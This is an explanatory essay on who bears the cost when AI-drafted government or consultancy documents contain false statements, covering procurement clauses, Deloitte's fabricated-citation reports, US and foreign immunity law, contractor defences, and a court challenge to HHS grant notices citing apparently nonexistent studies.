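A county can't write its own purchasing regulation, so several bodies offer wording that smaller buyers can copy. The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly American state and local agencies that the city of San José started, publishes a template vendor agreement and a form called the AI FactSheet. On the form, the seller describes the system's performance and the conditions in which it works badly. If the seller reports an error rate and the contract makes the form binding, the county can hold the seller to that rate, even though the form sets no general accuracy standard. Any right to money still depends on the liability and indemnity terms in the contract the county signs, and a seller may refuse to change its own terms for a small county.

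The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI come from a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission. One version covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version covers other systems. The high-risk version follows the Act closely and requires an appropriate level of accuracy, with the measures for each system recorded in the contract. The clauses deal with matters specific to AI and leave liability, payment and acceptance to the rest of the contract. A city using them could therefore have a usable definition of failure but no indemnity against a false document, unless it added one.

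Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes two sets of model clauses, one for buying an AI system and another for sellers that use AI while providing a service. The second set mainly covers the seller's duty to tell the buyer about the AI and get the buyer's approval. Neither set fixes a general error rate for AI output, and the buyer's compensation depends on the main contract to which it adds the clauses.

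Most of these documents give the buyer information and control, and some help define a breach. None of them automatically makes the seller pay for harm that a false statement causes to a member of the public.

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

In the best-known case of the second kind of purchase, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave the consulting firm Deloitte a contract worth about $290,000 (A$440,000) to review the department's system for penalizing welfare recipients who miss obligations such as appointments. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

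Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found the errors by reading the report. One passage credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university, with a book well outside her field. Rudge knew her work and had never heard of the book, which did not exist. The report cited other nonexistent research and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The *Australian Financial Review* broke the story in late August (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

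The department put a corrected version on its website on October 3. This version was the first to disclose that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Deloitte removed the false quotation and the references to nonexistent reports, and wrote that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. The department confirmed that some footnotes and references had been wrong. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, but neither side had yet published the amount. Senator Barbara Pocock of the Australian Greens called for Deloitte to return the whole $290,000.

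The claim that the errors did not affect the findings is hard to judge. Perhaps Deloitte's staff reached their conclusions from the department's records and added the references later, in which case the false references did little harm to the advice, though the department had still paid for research that did not exist. But if a consultancy can delete a source without changing the conclusion, the source contributed little to it, and a reader might reasonably ask what else in the report is unnecessary. Deloitte also had a strong interest in calling the errors minor, because admitting that they had affected the recommendations could have exposed it to a much larger claim.

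The recovery went no further than Deloitte. If Deloitte had tried to recover the refund from the companies behind the model, it would probably have faced terms much like those in the flood-letter example. The refund was small next to Deloitte's spending on AI. In September 2025 Deloitte said it would invest $3 billion in generative AI by its 2030 financial year, and even the full $290,000 is about one ten-thousandth of that. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the $3 billion is a global figure and the Australian firm is a separate member of the network. The bad publicity may have hurt Deloitte more than the refund did.

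### Newfoundland and Labrador

A month and a half later, the *Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, found similar errors in a 526-page report on health workers that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The province had published the report in May 2025 and had paid just under C$1.6 million for it in eight instalments, roughly four times the price of the Australian report.

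These errors seem closer to the report's substance. According to the *Independent*, Deloitte drew on made-up papers for conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. Deloitte's report also named real researchers as authors of papers they had not written. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy of Dalhousie University, had worked with only three of the six other people listed as co-authors of her supposed paper.

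Deloitte Canada told Paoli that it stood by the recommendations, that it was correcting a small number of citations, and that it had used AI only to support some of the research citations, not to write the report. If that is right, a fairly narrow use of AI was enough to introduce the errors, and the firm used it for the part of the work where a language model most easily invents things.

Paoli found no public information about a repayment as of November 25, 2025. The report was still on the government's website, and the province's new government had not commented on the errors. Two Deloitte clients thus got different responses to a similar fault. Timing may be part of the reason, since the Australian department settled with Deloitte after weeks of press coverage, while the Canadian story was only a few days old when Paoli wrote.

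### What a government can do about a defective report

Suppose a province pays a consultancy $200,000 in four equal instalments for advice on rural health care. The consultancy recommends mobile clinics because of a study that does not exist. The province spends $2 million on them and they don't work.

The mildest remedy is to make the consultancy redo the work at its own cost. Under the usual US federal terms, an agency can require a contractor to perform defective services again at no extra charge. Deloitte's revised Australian report is a remedy of this kind. Redoing the work is a good remedy if the buyer finds the error before anyone acts on it, but a corrected report would not bring back the $2 million. The same people may also repeat their mistake unless somebody outside the consultancy checks the new version.

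If the province has not yet paid everything, it can withhold payment for work that does not meet the contract. This is simpler than claiming a refund, because it leaves the consultancy to go to court if it disagrees. But the province can withhold only what it still owes, which is $50,000 if one instalment is outstanding. After the last payment it has nothing left to withhold, and errors like Deloitte's came to light after publication. A buyer that expects trouble can make the last instalment larger and pay it only after an independent check of the references.

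The next remedy is a refund or a price cut. The province can recover at most the $200,000 it paid this way, and it may get less if parts of the report are usable. US federal terms also require an agency that has accepted a defective item to act within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the defect. Searching for the title of a cited study takes a minute or two, so a consultancy could argue that the agency should have found a false citation almost immediately.

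To recover the $2 million, the province would have to claim damages and show that the false study breached the contract, that it caused the decision to buy the clinics, and that the loss was foreseeable. The consultancy would probably answer that the minister had other reasons for wanting clinics, or that the contract excludes indirect losses and caps the rest. Causation is the hardest part to prove when the government has accepted that the recommendations still stand, because the consultancy could use that statement as evidence that the false sources changed nothing. If the province settles for a partial refund, it may also give up any larger claim, depending on the settlement's terms.

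Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A consultancy that billed for a literature review nobody had carried out could be liable. A careless error in a footnote would not be enough, and the government would have to prove that the falsehood mattered to its decision to pay.

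The most severe step is to exclude the consultancy from future contracts. US agencies can bar a company, generally for no more than three years. They also record how contractors performed, so a consultancy with a bad review can lose later bids without being formally banned. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets a public body exclude a bidder whose serious breach of an earlier public contract led to termination, damages or a settlement. A large consultancy probably fears losing public work much more than paying a refund. But a ban can also hurt the government, which may have few other suppliers with the same skills, and it would look excessive for a handful of faulty footnotes.

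All of these remedies belong to the government that signed the contract. A refund is based on the price of the work, not the harm it caused. In the clinic example, the province could recover its whole fee and still be $2 million worse off, whereas a full refund for a report with one harmless false footnote would far exceed the damage. The people affected by a report are usually not parties to the contract and receive none of the refund. If a welfare recipient had lost a payment because of a false statement in a consultant's report, the department's refund would not have replaced it. If the recipient sued, the consultancy might also try to claim a share of the government's immunity. A consultant who is a licensed engineer or lawyer could also face professional discipline.

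### Whether consultants must disclose their use of AI

After the Deloitte cases, a natural reform was to make consultants disclose when they use AI. The first draft of GSA's rules would have gone some way towards this. It covered AI that a contractor used to perform a contract as well as AI that it supplied to the government, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). The rules would probably have applied to a consultancy that drafted a federal report with a chatbot.

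GSA then narrowed the clause's scope after industry objected. The June draft excluded AI that was only "incidental" to the main purpose of the purchase, without defining the word. The final clause applies when the government buys AI, and it excludes contractors' internal tools that the government neither receives nor uses, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A US contract like Deloitte's Australian one would normally fall outside the clause. GSA had reason to narrow it, since a clause covering every spelling checker and search tool in a contractor's office would be expensive to follow and almost impossible to police. As a result, the most detailed US rules on AI accuracy apply when the government drafts a document itself with AI it has bought, but mostly not when it pays someone else to draft it.

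An agency can still write a disclosure requirement into a particular contract, as OMB suggested in 2025. The buyer would then know which reports need a closer look, and a consultancy that hid its use of AI would commit a separate breach, easier to prove than carelessness. But if the buyer approves the use of AI and accepts a warning that the output may contain errors, the consultancy may later argue that the buyer took on the risk. The buyer can prevent this by making the consultancy responsible in the contract for every fact and source in the report, however it produced them.

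## Why people harmed by an official error rarely win damages from the government

Since a consultancy's refund goes to the government, a person who acted on a false report has to sue someone to recover their losses. In the flood-letter example, the obvious defendant is the county, whose employee signed the letter. A private surveyor who carelessly gave the same answer might well owe the buyer damages, but in many American states public immunity would protect the county.

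Sovereign immunity comes from the English principle that nobody could sue the Crown without its consent. American legislatures have since consented to many kinds of lawsuit, including most claims over crashes involving government vehicles. They have been much less willing to allow claims for harm caused by false statements.

### What the Federal Tort Claims Act allows

Congress consented to some tort suits against the federal government in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages, and negligence is the most common kind. A claim under the Act has to pass several tests, and failing any one defeats it.

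The claimant must first ask the agency for the money, generally within two years, and can sue only if the agency refuses or takes more than six months to answer. The harm must come from the careless or wrongful act of a federal employee doing their job. Contractors do not count as employees, so if a consultancy wrote the false sentence, the claimant has to show that a federal employee was careless, perhaps by publishing the report unread.

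A claim against the government also fails unless a private person would be liable for the same conduct under the law of the state where it happened. Many states hold private businesses liable for careless statements. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), New York's highest court held a firm of public weighers liable to a buyer who overpaid because the firm's weight certificate was wrong, even though the seller had ordered the certificate.

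The buyer of the flooded house could get this far against a federal agency. But Congress excluded some claims from the Act, including any claim arising out of misrepresentation, libel, slander or deceit, and any claim based on a discretionary decision.

### A bad appraisal in Virginia

The leading decision on misrepresentation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Neustadt* (1961). In 1957 the Neustadts bought a house in Virginia for $24,000. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, had inspected the house and valued it at $22,750. The law required the sellers to give the buyers a written statement of that value. Within a month of moving in, the couple saw cracks spread through the walls and ceilings. A trial judge found that a careful appraiser would have noticed serious defects and that the house had been worth only $16,000. The judge ordered the government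 to pay the Neustadts the $8,000 they had overpaid, and an appeals court agreed.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. The Neustadts had argued that their complaint was about a careless inspection and that the false statement was incidental. The Court answered that failing to take care in obtaining and passing on information that someone will rely on is negligent misrepresentation. Congress had also excluded "deceit", which already covers deliberate lies, so "misrepresentation" had to cover honest mistakes too. Congress had not meant the appraisal as a promise to buyers, since the appraisal's main purpose was to protect the government's insurance fund.

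This reasoning defeats the arguments a victim of an AI-introduced error would naturally make. Blaming the employee who never checked the draft would not help the buyer, because skipping a check is one way of being careless in obtaining information. The Court cited with approval an earlier case in which federal inspectors wrongly reported that a herd of cattle was diseased. The owner sold the animals cheaply, sued over the inspection and lost.

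The federal case closest to the flood letter is *Baroni v. United States* (1981), decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The FHA had approved a subdivision on condition that the builder raise certain lots above the height of a flood expected once in 50 years. It got the height wrong, and the houses flooded in 1973 and again in 1975. The owners had bought later and had never received a statement from the agency, so they argued that their claim could not be about misrepresentation. The court replied that their loss still came from a wrong figure the agency had given the builder. If they had relied on the figure, the exception would have barred their claim, and because they had not, they had no misrepresentation claim.

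### When the government does more than make a statement

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Block v. Neal* (1983) limited the exception. Onilea Neal borrowed $21,170 from the Farmers Home Administration, a federal lender to rural residents, to build a prefabricated house in Tennessee. An official inspected the site three times and reported that the work matched the approved plans. The heat pump then failed, and the agency found 13 other defects. The builder refused to fix them, and the agency would not pay for the repairs.

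The justices let Neal's claim continue because it concerned bad supervision. Officials could have rejected defective work or withheld the final payment, which might have kept the builder from handing over the house in that state. Neal could have suffered this loss even if nobody had sent her a report, whereas the Neustadts lost money only because they believed one. The Court decided only that this exception did not block Neal's claim, not whether she should win.

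The buyer's claim over the flood letter fails under this distinction because the office only sent a letter. The distinction favours people whom officials harm by acting on a false document themselves. The Fifth Circuit compared two livestock cases. In one, an owner gave animals a dangerous vaccine after officials wrongly reported cholera, and the exception defeated the claim. In the other, officials destroyed the animals themselves after a wrong diagnosis, and the claim survived. By the same reasoning, a homeowner might have a claim if a federal agency demolished the house because an AI-drafted inspection report gave the wrong address.

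### Decisions that involve policy

Under the Supreme Court's test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the exception for discretionary decisions covers conduct in which an official had a real choice and the choice involved public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. Looking up a parcel on a flood map involves no policy, but choosing a drafting tool or deciding how many staff should review its output probably does. So if a claimant tries to avoid the misrepresentation exception by attacking the agency's decision to adopt AI, this exception may bar the claim instead. The agency could lose this protection if a binding rule required its staff to check each letter and they skipped the check, because the rule left them no choice.

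Suing the employee does not help either. Federal law makes the United States the defendant in nearly all negligence suits over a federal employee's work, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that the government replaces the employee even when an exception to its liability defeats the claim. Prosecutors, police officers and judges also have personal immunities.

### Wrong advice does not bind the government

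A person who can't get damages might ask a court to hold the government to what its employee wrote. A rule called estoppel often allows this between private parties. If one person leads another to rely on a statement, the first can't go back on it in a way that harms the other. The rule rarely works against the US government.

In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurance agent had told a farmer that an entire wheat crop qualified for federal crop insurance. After the crop failed, the government's insurer refused to pay for the part the farmer had reseeded, because a regulation excluded it. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but it held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding their authority. The regulation bound the farmer whether or not the farmer had read it. The majority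 repeated an old saying that people must "turn square corners" with the government, which it explained as a duty of judges to respect the conditions Congress sets on public money. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, objected that the government should have to turn square corners too.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) gave the rule a constitutional basis in claims for money. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. Before taking overtime as a school bus driver in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist about the limit. The specialist described the limit as it stood before Congress changed it in 1982 and gave him an out-of-date official form. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, exceeded the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

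The Court refused to restore the payments. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as a statute provides, and no statute provided a pension for someone who had earned that much. If a government employee's mistake could create a right to payment, employees could commit money that Congress had refused to spend. The justices noted that they had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that they had reviewed, but they left open whether some other kind of claim might succeed.

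An AI drafting tool that had learned a repealed rule from old documents could easily repeat it in an official letter, leaving the reader in Richmond's position. Agencies still use the Richmond decision in small disputes. OPM, the federal personnel office, cited it in rejecting an employee's claim about restored annual leave (forfeited leave that an agency credits back). GAO, the audit agency of Congress, applied it to interest on a military deposit account. But GAO also quoted guidance that lets an agency pay interest caused by its own errors if it has authority to spend money that way. Compensation for people in Richmond's position therefore depends mostly on whether Congress has authorized a remedy.

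Some state courts are more flexible. In *City of Long Beach v. Mansell* (1970), California's supreme court allowed estoppel against public bodies where justice requires it and the result would not defeat an important public policy. Estoppel might help someone who built a shed because of a wrong letter about permits and now faces a fine. It would do little for the buyer of the flooded house, because holding the county to its letter would not repair the damage.

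### State law: California and Washington

In California, under section 818.8 of the Government Code, a public entity is not liable when an employee's misrepresentation injures someone, "whether or not such misrepresentation be negligent or intentional." Section 822.2 protects the employee too, except in cases of "actual fraud, corruption or actual malice." If a county employee lied to the buyer, the employee might have to pay damages, but the county would still be immune.

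The state can win such cases before anyone hears evidence. In *LaBadie v. State of California* (1989), an appeals court upheld the first-stage dismissal of a claim that the state had made careless false statements in connection with spraying against the medfly, a fruit pest. *Soto v. State of California* (1997), excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, quotes that decision on the scope of the immunity.

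California's immunity has limits. In *Johnson v. State* (1968), a foster mother sued because officials had placed a youth in her home without warning her of his violent history, and he attacked her. The state's supreme court let the claim continue because it read section 818.8 as covering mainly financial harm in business dealings. A false statement that gets someone hurt may therefore lead to damages, although one about land would not.

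Washington State, by contrast, makes local governments liable for their torts "to the same extent as if they were a private person or corporation," and the statute, RCW 4.96.010, has no exception for misrepresentation. The courts limit this liability by holding that officials generally owe their duties to the public as a whole. But *Meaney v. Dodd* (1988) describes an exception for a person who asks a direct question, receives a clear wrong answer that the government intends them to rely on, and does rely on it. In *Rogers v. City of Toppenish* (1979), a city had to pay a buyer whom its zoning official had misinformed about what the land could be used for. The flood-letter buyer would have a real chance of winning damages in Washington if they had asked the county about the parcel.

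In North Carolina, whether someone can win damages from a local government can depend on the government's insurance. The UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* explains that a local government may give up immunity by buying liability insurance, and that courts also consider whether the activity was governmental or more like a business. A county that bought a policy excluding AI-related claims might therefore keep its immunity for those claims.

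### Whether an AI company can share the government's protection

Someone who can't sue the government may sue the company that supplied it. Federal contractors can claim protection in two ways, both of which depend on how closely they followed the government's orders.

The older one comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders, and the work washed away part of a neighbour's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out the government's will if the government had validly authorized the work.

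In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and the pilot's father blamed the design of the escape hatch, which opened outward as the government's contract required. The Court held that a manufacturer is protected from liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers known to the manufacturer but not to the government. Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026), in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, note that courts disagree on whether *Boyle* covers contracts for services.

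Two decisions in 2026 made both defences less useful to contractors. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), people held in a private immigration detention centre in Colorado sued its operator, alleging that it made them clean without pay under threat of solitary confinement and paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that it had followed the government's instructions. The trial judge found that it had gone far beyond them, and GEO tried to appeal immediately. Mann's *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal* explains that the justices distinguished immunity, which spares a party from answering in court, from a defence, which a party can win on only by going through the case. *Yearsley* gives only a defence, so GEO had to wait until the case ended to appeal.

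The federal government sided with the detainees against its own contractor, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*. A trial judge can still permit an early appeal, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) points out, but Sacilotto and colleagues say judges rarely do. A contractor facing years of legal costs has more reason to settle.

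Two months later, the US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) narrowed the protection itself. An employee of a Fluor subcontractor severely injured a soldier, Winston Hencely, in a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan, and the army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. The Court ruled six to three that federal law did not block Hencely's suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct. The majority also repeated two points from *Boyle* that matter for software, that a contractor generally gets no protection for a stock model or for a defect that the government's specifications did not address. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer still has to build it safely.

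An AI drafting service looks much more like the air conditioner than the helicopter. The agency buys a standard product and uses it to draft letters, but does not specify how the model should choose its words or order it to state a false flood zone. The US General Services Administration's new contract clause requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy, so a supplier that ignored a known fault would be departing from its instructions, much as Fluor allegedly did.

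The supplier would have a stronger defense if the agency had caused the fault. Suppose an agency required the tool to use a particular flood map, the supplier warned that the map was out of date, and the agency told it to go ahead. The supplier could then argue that it had built what the government specified, and would have a fair chance of meeting all three of *Boyle*'s conditions.

These defences protect federal contractors. A county's supplier in California would look to state law, where the immunity in section 822.2 covers public employees, a term the code defines to exclude independent contractors. Without that immunity the supplier is open to a claim, but the buyer would still have to prove that the supplier owed a duty to a stranger.

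### Countries where public bodies pay for careless statements

In Australia, the leading case is *Shaddock v Parramatta City Council* (1981). A company planning to redevelop land near Sydney had its solicitor ask the council in writing whether any road-widening proposals affected the site. The council's certificate mentioned none, although there were such proposals and the council usually disclosed them. The High Court held the council liable in negligence because a public body that supplies information on a serious matter, knowing that the person asking will probably act on it, must take reasonable care. The judges did not extend this duty to an earlier telephone answer from someone the caller could not identify, so the official written form mattered.

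Britain applies broadly similar principles, but the buyers won in *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council* (1989), a case that closely resembles *Neustadt*. A council lending money for a house sent its own surveyor to value it, the surveyor missed serious structural problems, and the buyers relied on the valuation. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made the council pay and refused to enforce its disclaimer, finding it unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act. The American buyers lost because of how Congress had worded an exception, and no British statute gave the council an equivalent one.

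Canadian courts also hold public bodies liable for some wrong answers. In *Windsor Motors v District of Powell River* (1969), a British Columbia municipality had to compensate a car dealer after its licence inspector wrongly approved the dealer's chosen site. Governments remain immune for core policy decisions, which the Supreme Court of Canada defined in *Nelson (City) v Marchi* (2021) as choices about public policy that weigh social, economic or political factors. This immunity would probably cover the policy of using AI, but probably not a wrong answer to one applicant.

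A private company has already lost a Canadian case over a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares and received the answer that customers could apply after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found negligent misrepresentation, as the UNC School of Government recounts. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

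The ruling does not bind other courts, and Moffatt was a customer, which made it easy to find a duty of care. But the tribunal treated the chatbot's answer like any other text on the site. If a US federal agency's chatbot had given the answer, *Neustadt* would probably have defeated a claim for damages, and *Richmond* would probably have defeated a claim for the refund.

### Reasons for the immunity, and objections to it

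The U.S. Supreme Court gave two practical reasons in *Richmond*. People would bring endless claims of misinformation, real and imagined, which would drain public money unpredictably, and the government might respond by giving out less free information. Under the Constitution, legislators, not judges or clerks, are also supposed to decide how to spend taxes. *Neustadt* points out that many federal programs require officials to collect and publish information, and any error in it could lead to a lawsuit.

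Whether paying damages would cost a county too much depends on the error rate. At one $300,000 error per thousand letters, the rate assumed earlier for the seller's price, the county would need an extra $300 per letter to cover its losses. At one in 10,000, it would need $30, which many house buyers would gladly pay for an answer they could rely on.

The fear that liability would stop officials from answering questions is harder to assess. Australian and British councils have kept issuing property certificates despite decades of possible liability, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. But New South Wales gave its councils a special defence for flood advice, so its legislators evidently took the risk seriously.

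The main objection to immunity is that it is unfair for one person to bear the loss from an error when the whole public benefits from cheap official information. Immunity also weakens a public body's financial incentive to check its documents, although damages might not restore much of that incentive. The Treasury pays most judgments against federal agencies from a separate fund, so the office that made the mistake may not bear the cost. Damages would matter more to a county that pays its own claims or whose insurance premium rises.

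A compromise would be to let people recover damages only for errors in formal written answers, up to a fixed amount. *Shaddock* already partly distinguishes formal written answers from other answers, and a cap would address much of the concern about unpredictable costs. Someone with a very large loss would still have to bear the amount above the cap.

### Whether AI authorship changes the rules

The immunities depend on the kind of claim, not on how the official wrote the document. A letter that misleads a buyer is a misrepresentation under section 818.8 or the federal Act whether an official or an AI drafted it.

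AI could make it harder to meet the Federal Tort Claims Act's requirement that a government employee was careless, because software is not an employee. A claimant harmed by a letter can point to the official who signed it, but when a chatbot answers a member of the public directly, the claimant has to find the person who set it up badly or ignored complaints. The government would then argue that these were policy choices.

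A warning could also weaken a claim for damages. New York City's chatbot wrongly told users that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The site warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content," so the city could argue that relying on its answers was unreasonable. A signed letter on official paper usually carries no such warning, even if the same kind of model wrote it.

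Where the law allows damages for carelessness, AI may make the carelessness easier to prove. A log showing that an employee approved a draft ten seconds after the software produced it would be strong evidence that nobody had checked the flood map. American courts have rarely had to address these points. The UNC School of Government found that North Carolina's courts had not yet decided whether a local government is liable for its chatbot's false statements.

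### The flood letter in California, in a federal office and in Australia

Suppose the county is in California and the buyer sues it for the $300,000. The county would rely on section 818.8. The buyer might argue that the case resembles *Johnson*, because water physically damaged the house. The county would answer that the letter did not cause the flood and that the real complaint is about a bad purchase, and it would probably win. Section 822.2 would protect the employee, because failing to check a draft is not fraud or malice, and the buyer would bear the whole loss.

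If a federal agency had sent the letter, the buyer would file a claim with the agency, wait for a refusal and then sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act. *Neustadt* would defeat the claim even if the state's law made private businesses liable for such a letter, and *Baroni* shows that this is true even when the loss is flood damage. Estoppel would fail too, because no statute provides compensation for a wrong flood letter. The buyer would again recover nothing, and a court order cancelling the letter would not pay for the repairs.

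In New South Wales, the buyer could rely on *Shaddock*, especially after asking for the information in writing. The council's best defence would be section 733 of the state's Local Government Act 1993, which protects councils that give flood advice in good faith. An Australian federal court considered an earlier version of that defence in *Mid Density Developments v Rockdale Municipal Council* (1993), where the council had issued certificates without properly consulting flood information it already held. The court decided that good faith required a real attempt to answer the question.

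That reasoning applies very well to an AI-drafted letter. A council might keep the defence if its employee checked the map and misread it, but lose it and owe the buyer $300,000 if the employee signed the draft without opening the map. If the council had bought the drafting service on a developer's standard terms, it could recover at most the past year's fees of $60,000 from the developer, and probably far less, so the council and its insurer would probably pay nearly all of the damages.

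## How a faulty official document is corrected or set aside

Even when immunity bars a claim for damages, people can ask a court to set an official decision aside through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. If they win, the decision loses its legal effect, but nobody is compensated for the losses it has already caused.

### What an American court can cancel

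The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs most challenges to US federal agencies. It waives the government's immunity for claims that seek something other than money damages. The challenger needs a personal stake in the decision, and the decision must be final, which means the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. A letter cancelling a grant would qualify, but the flood letter probably would not, because it describes a parcel of land without changing anyone's rights.

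A judge can set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency fails this test if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion. Judges may not substitute their own policy views for the agency's. A fabricated citation is a problem under this test when the agency claims that the nonexistent research supports its decision.

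Judges also consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers cannot replace a fake study with a real one during the lawsuit. But the APA tells judges to consider whether an error did any harm, so a decision that cited ten real studies and one fake one would probably survive. Judges in Washington, D.C. sometimes leave a flawed decision in force while the agency repairs its reasoning, if cancelling it would cause serious disruption.

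A successful court challenge may only delay the result. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court let an agency reach the same result again after its first explanation had failed in court. An agency that cancelled a clinic's grant because of an invented study could lose in court and then cancel the grant again for a valid reason.

### The teen pregnancy grants

*Hennepin County v. HHS* shows how a faulty official document is corrected or set aside when an agency's sources seem to be fake. Since 2010, Congress has funded local programs to reduce teen pregnancy, and it appropriated $101 million for 2026. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programs that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to developing and testing new ones.

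On June 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting grant applications on new terms. Grantees would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy" (roughly, an understanding of how a healthy body works) and could not "normalize" sexual activity among minors. Three days later, HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants two years early. The cancelled funds came to nearly $70 million, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

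Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State, and Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, all grant holders, sued on July 14 along with SIECUS, a sex education group without a grant. In Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), they asked the court to suspend the new policy while the case continued.

The notices cited seven articles in their discussion of body literacy. Kate Talmor described a search for them in a sworn declaration that the plaintiffs filed. Five did not turn up as cited. Two of those appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

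Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on August 19. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he wrote that the studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations." He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. The legal test did not require that finding, because a made-up study is an equally bad reason whether AI or an official invented it.

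Crosscheck describes the result as a finding that HHS built its policy on citations that do not exist, which goes further than the judge did. The ruling was preliminary, made before HHS had produced its full record, and HHS had offered no evidence to contradict Talmor's account.

### The other reasons for blocking the policy

The suspect studies take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and the judge would very probably have blocked the policy without them. HHS had not defined terms such as "gender ideology" or the "normalization" of teen sex, so grantees had to guess what would lose them their funding. It had not answered the plaintiffs' evidence that teaching only abstinence does not generally reduce teen pregnancy. It had admitted in the notices that hardly any standards for teaching body literacy existed. HHS had also cut projects from five years to two without explaining why it had abandoned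 its earlier view that grantees needed longer.

Another judge on the same court had already cancelled a similar HHS policy in October 2025. Cooper thought parts of the new policy probably contradicted the statute too, but left that question for later.

HHS seems to have wanted this policy whatever the research showed, so the fake studies may have been harmless under the test of whether the outcome would have been the same without them. Crosscheck observes that the fabrications appear exactly where the law required evidence and none was available, which is also where someone drafting the notice would most have needed a citation.

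The footnotes probably still helped the plaintiffs, because anyone with a search engine can check seven references, while experts can spend months disputing whether abstinence teaching works. At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften the policy by telling the judge that not all programming had to address abstinence or body literacy. The judge gave this no weight because the notices required both.

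### Why the grants stayed cancelled

*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the new policy until a final ruling. It did not restore the cancelled grants.

The obstacle was the Tucker Act, which sends contract claims of more than $10,000 against the federal government to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized court. In two emergency rulings in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some lawsuits over cancelled grants belong there even when the grantees base their case on the APA. An ordinary federal court can still set aside the policy behind the cancellations, but as Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained in one of those rulings, doing so does not automatically revive the grants.

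It was unclear whether these grants were contracts. HHS had awarded them as "cooperative agreements", which the government uses to support a public purpose, not to buy something for itself. A contract needs an exchange, and judges disagree about whether a grantee's promise to follow the grant's conditions counts as one. The government's lawyer would not commit to calling the agreements contracts if the grantees sued for breach in the other court. Two pending appeals may settle the question.

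SIECUS had a stronger claim to this court's help than the grantees, because it had no agreement with HHS and so could hardly be suing on a contract. But a preliminary injunction also requires harm that a later ruling could not repair, and SIECUS had mainly shown that it might lose membership dues. The grantees' claim to this court's help was doubtful, but they had shown much worse and more urgent losses. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had started laying off staff, and King County expected to waste most of three years' research.

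The judge also worried that if a higher court disagreed, HHS might never recover the grant money it had paid out. The concern was reasonable, but acting on it left the risk with the grantees. A county that closes a program in August cannot easily reopen it two years later with the same staff.

### What happened to the money

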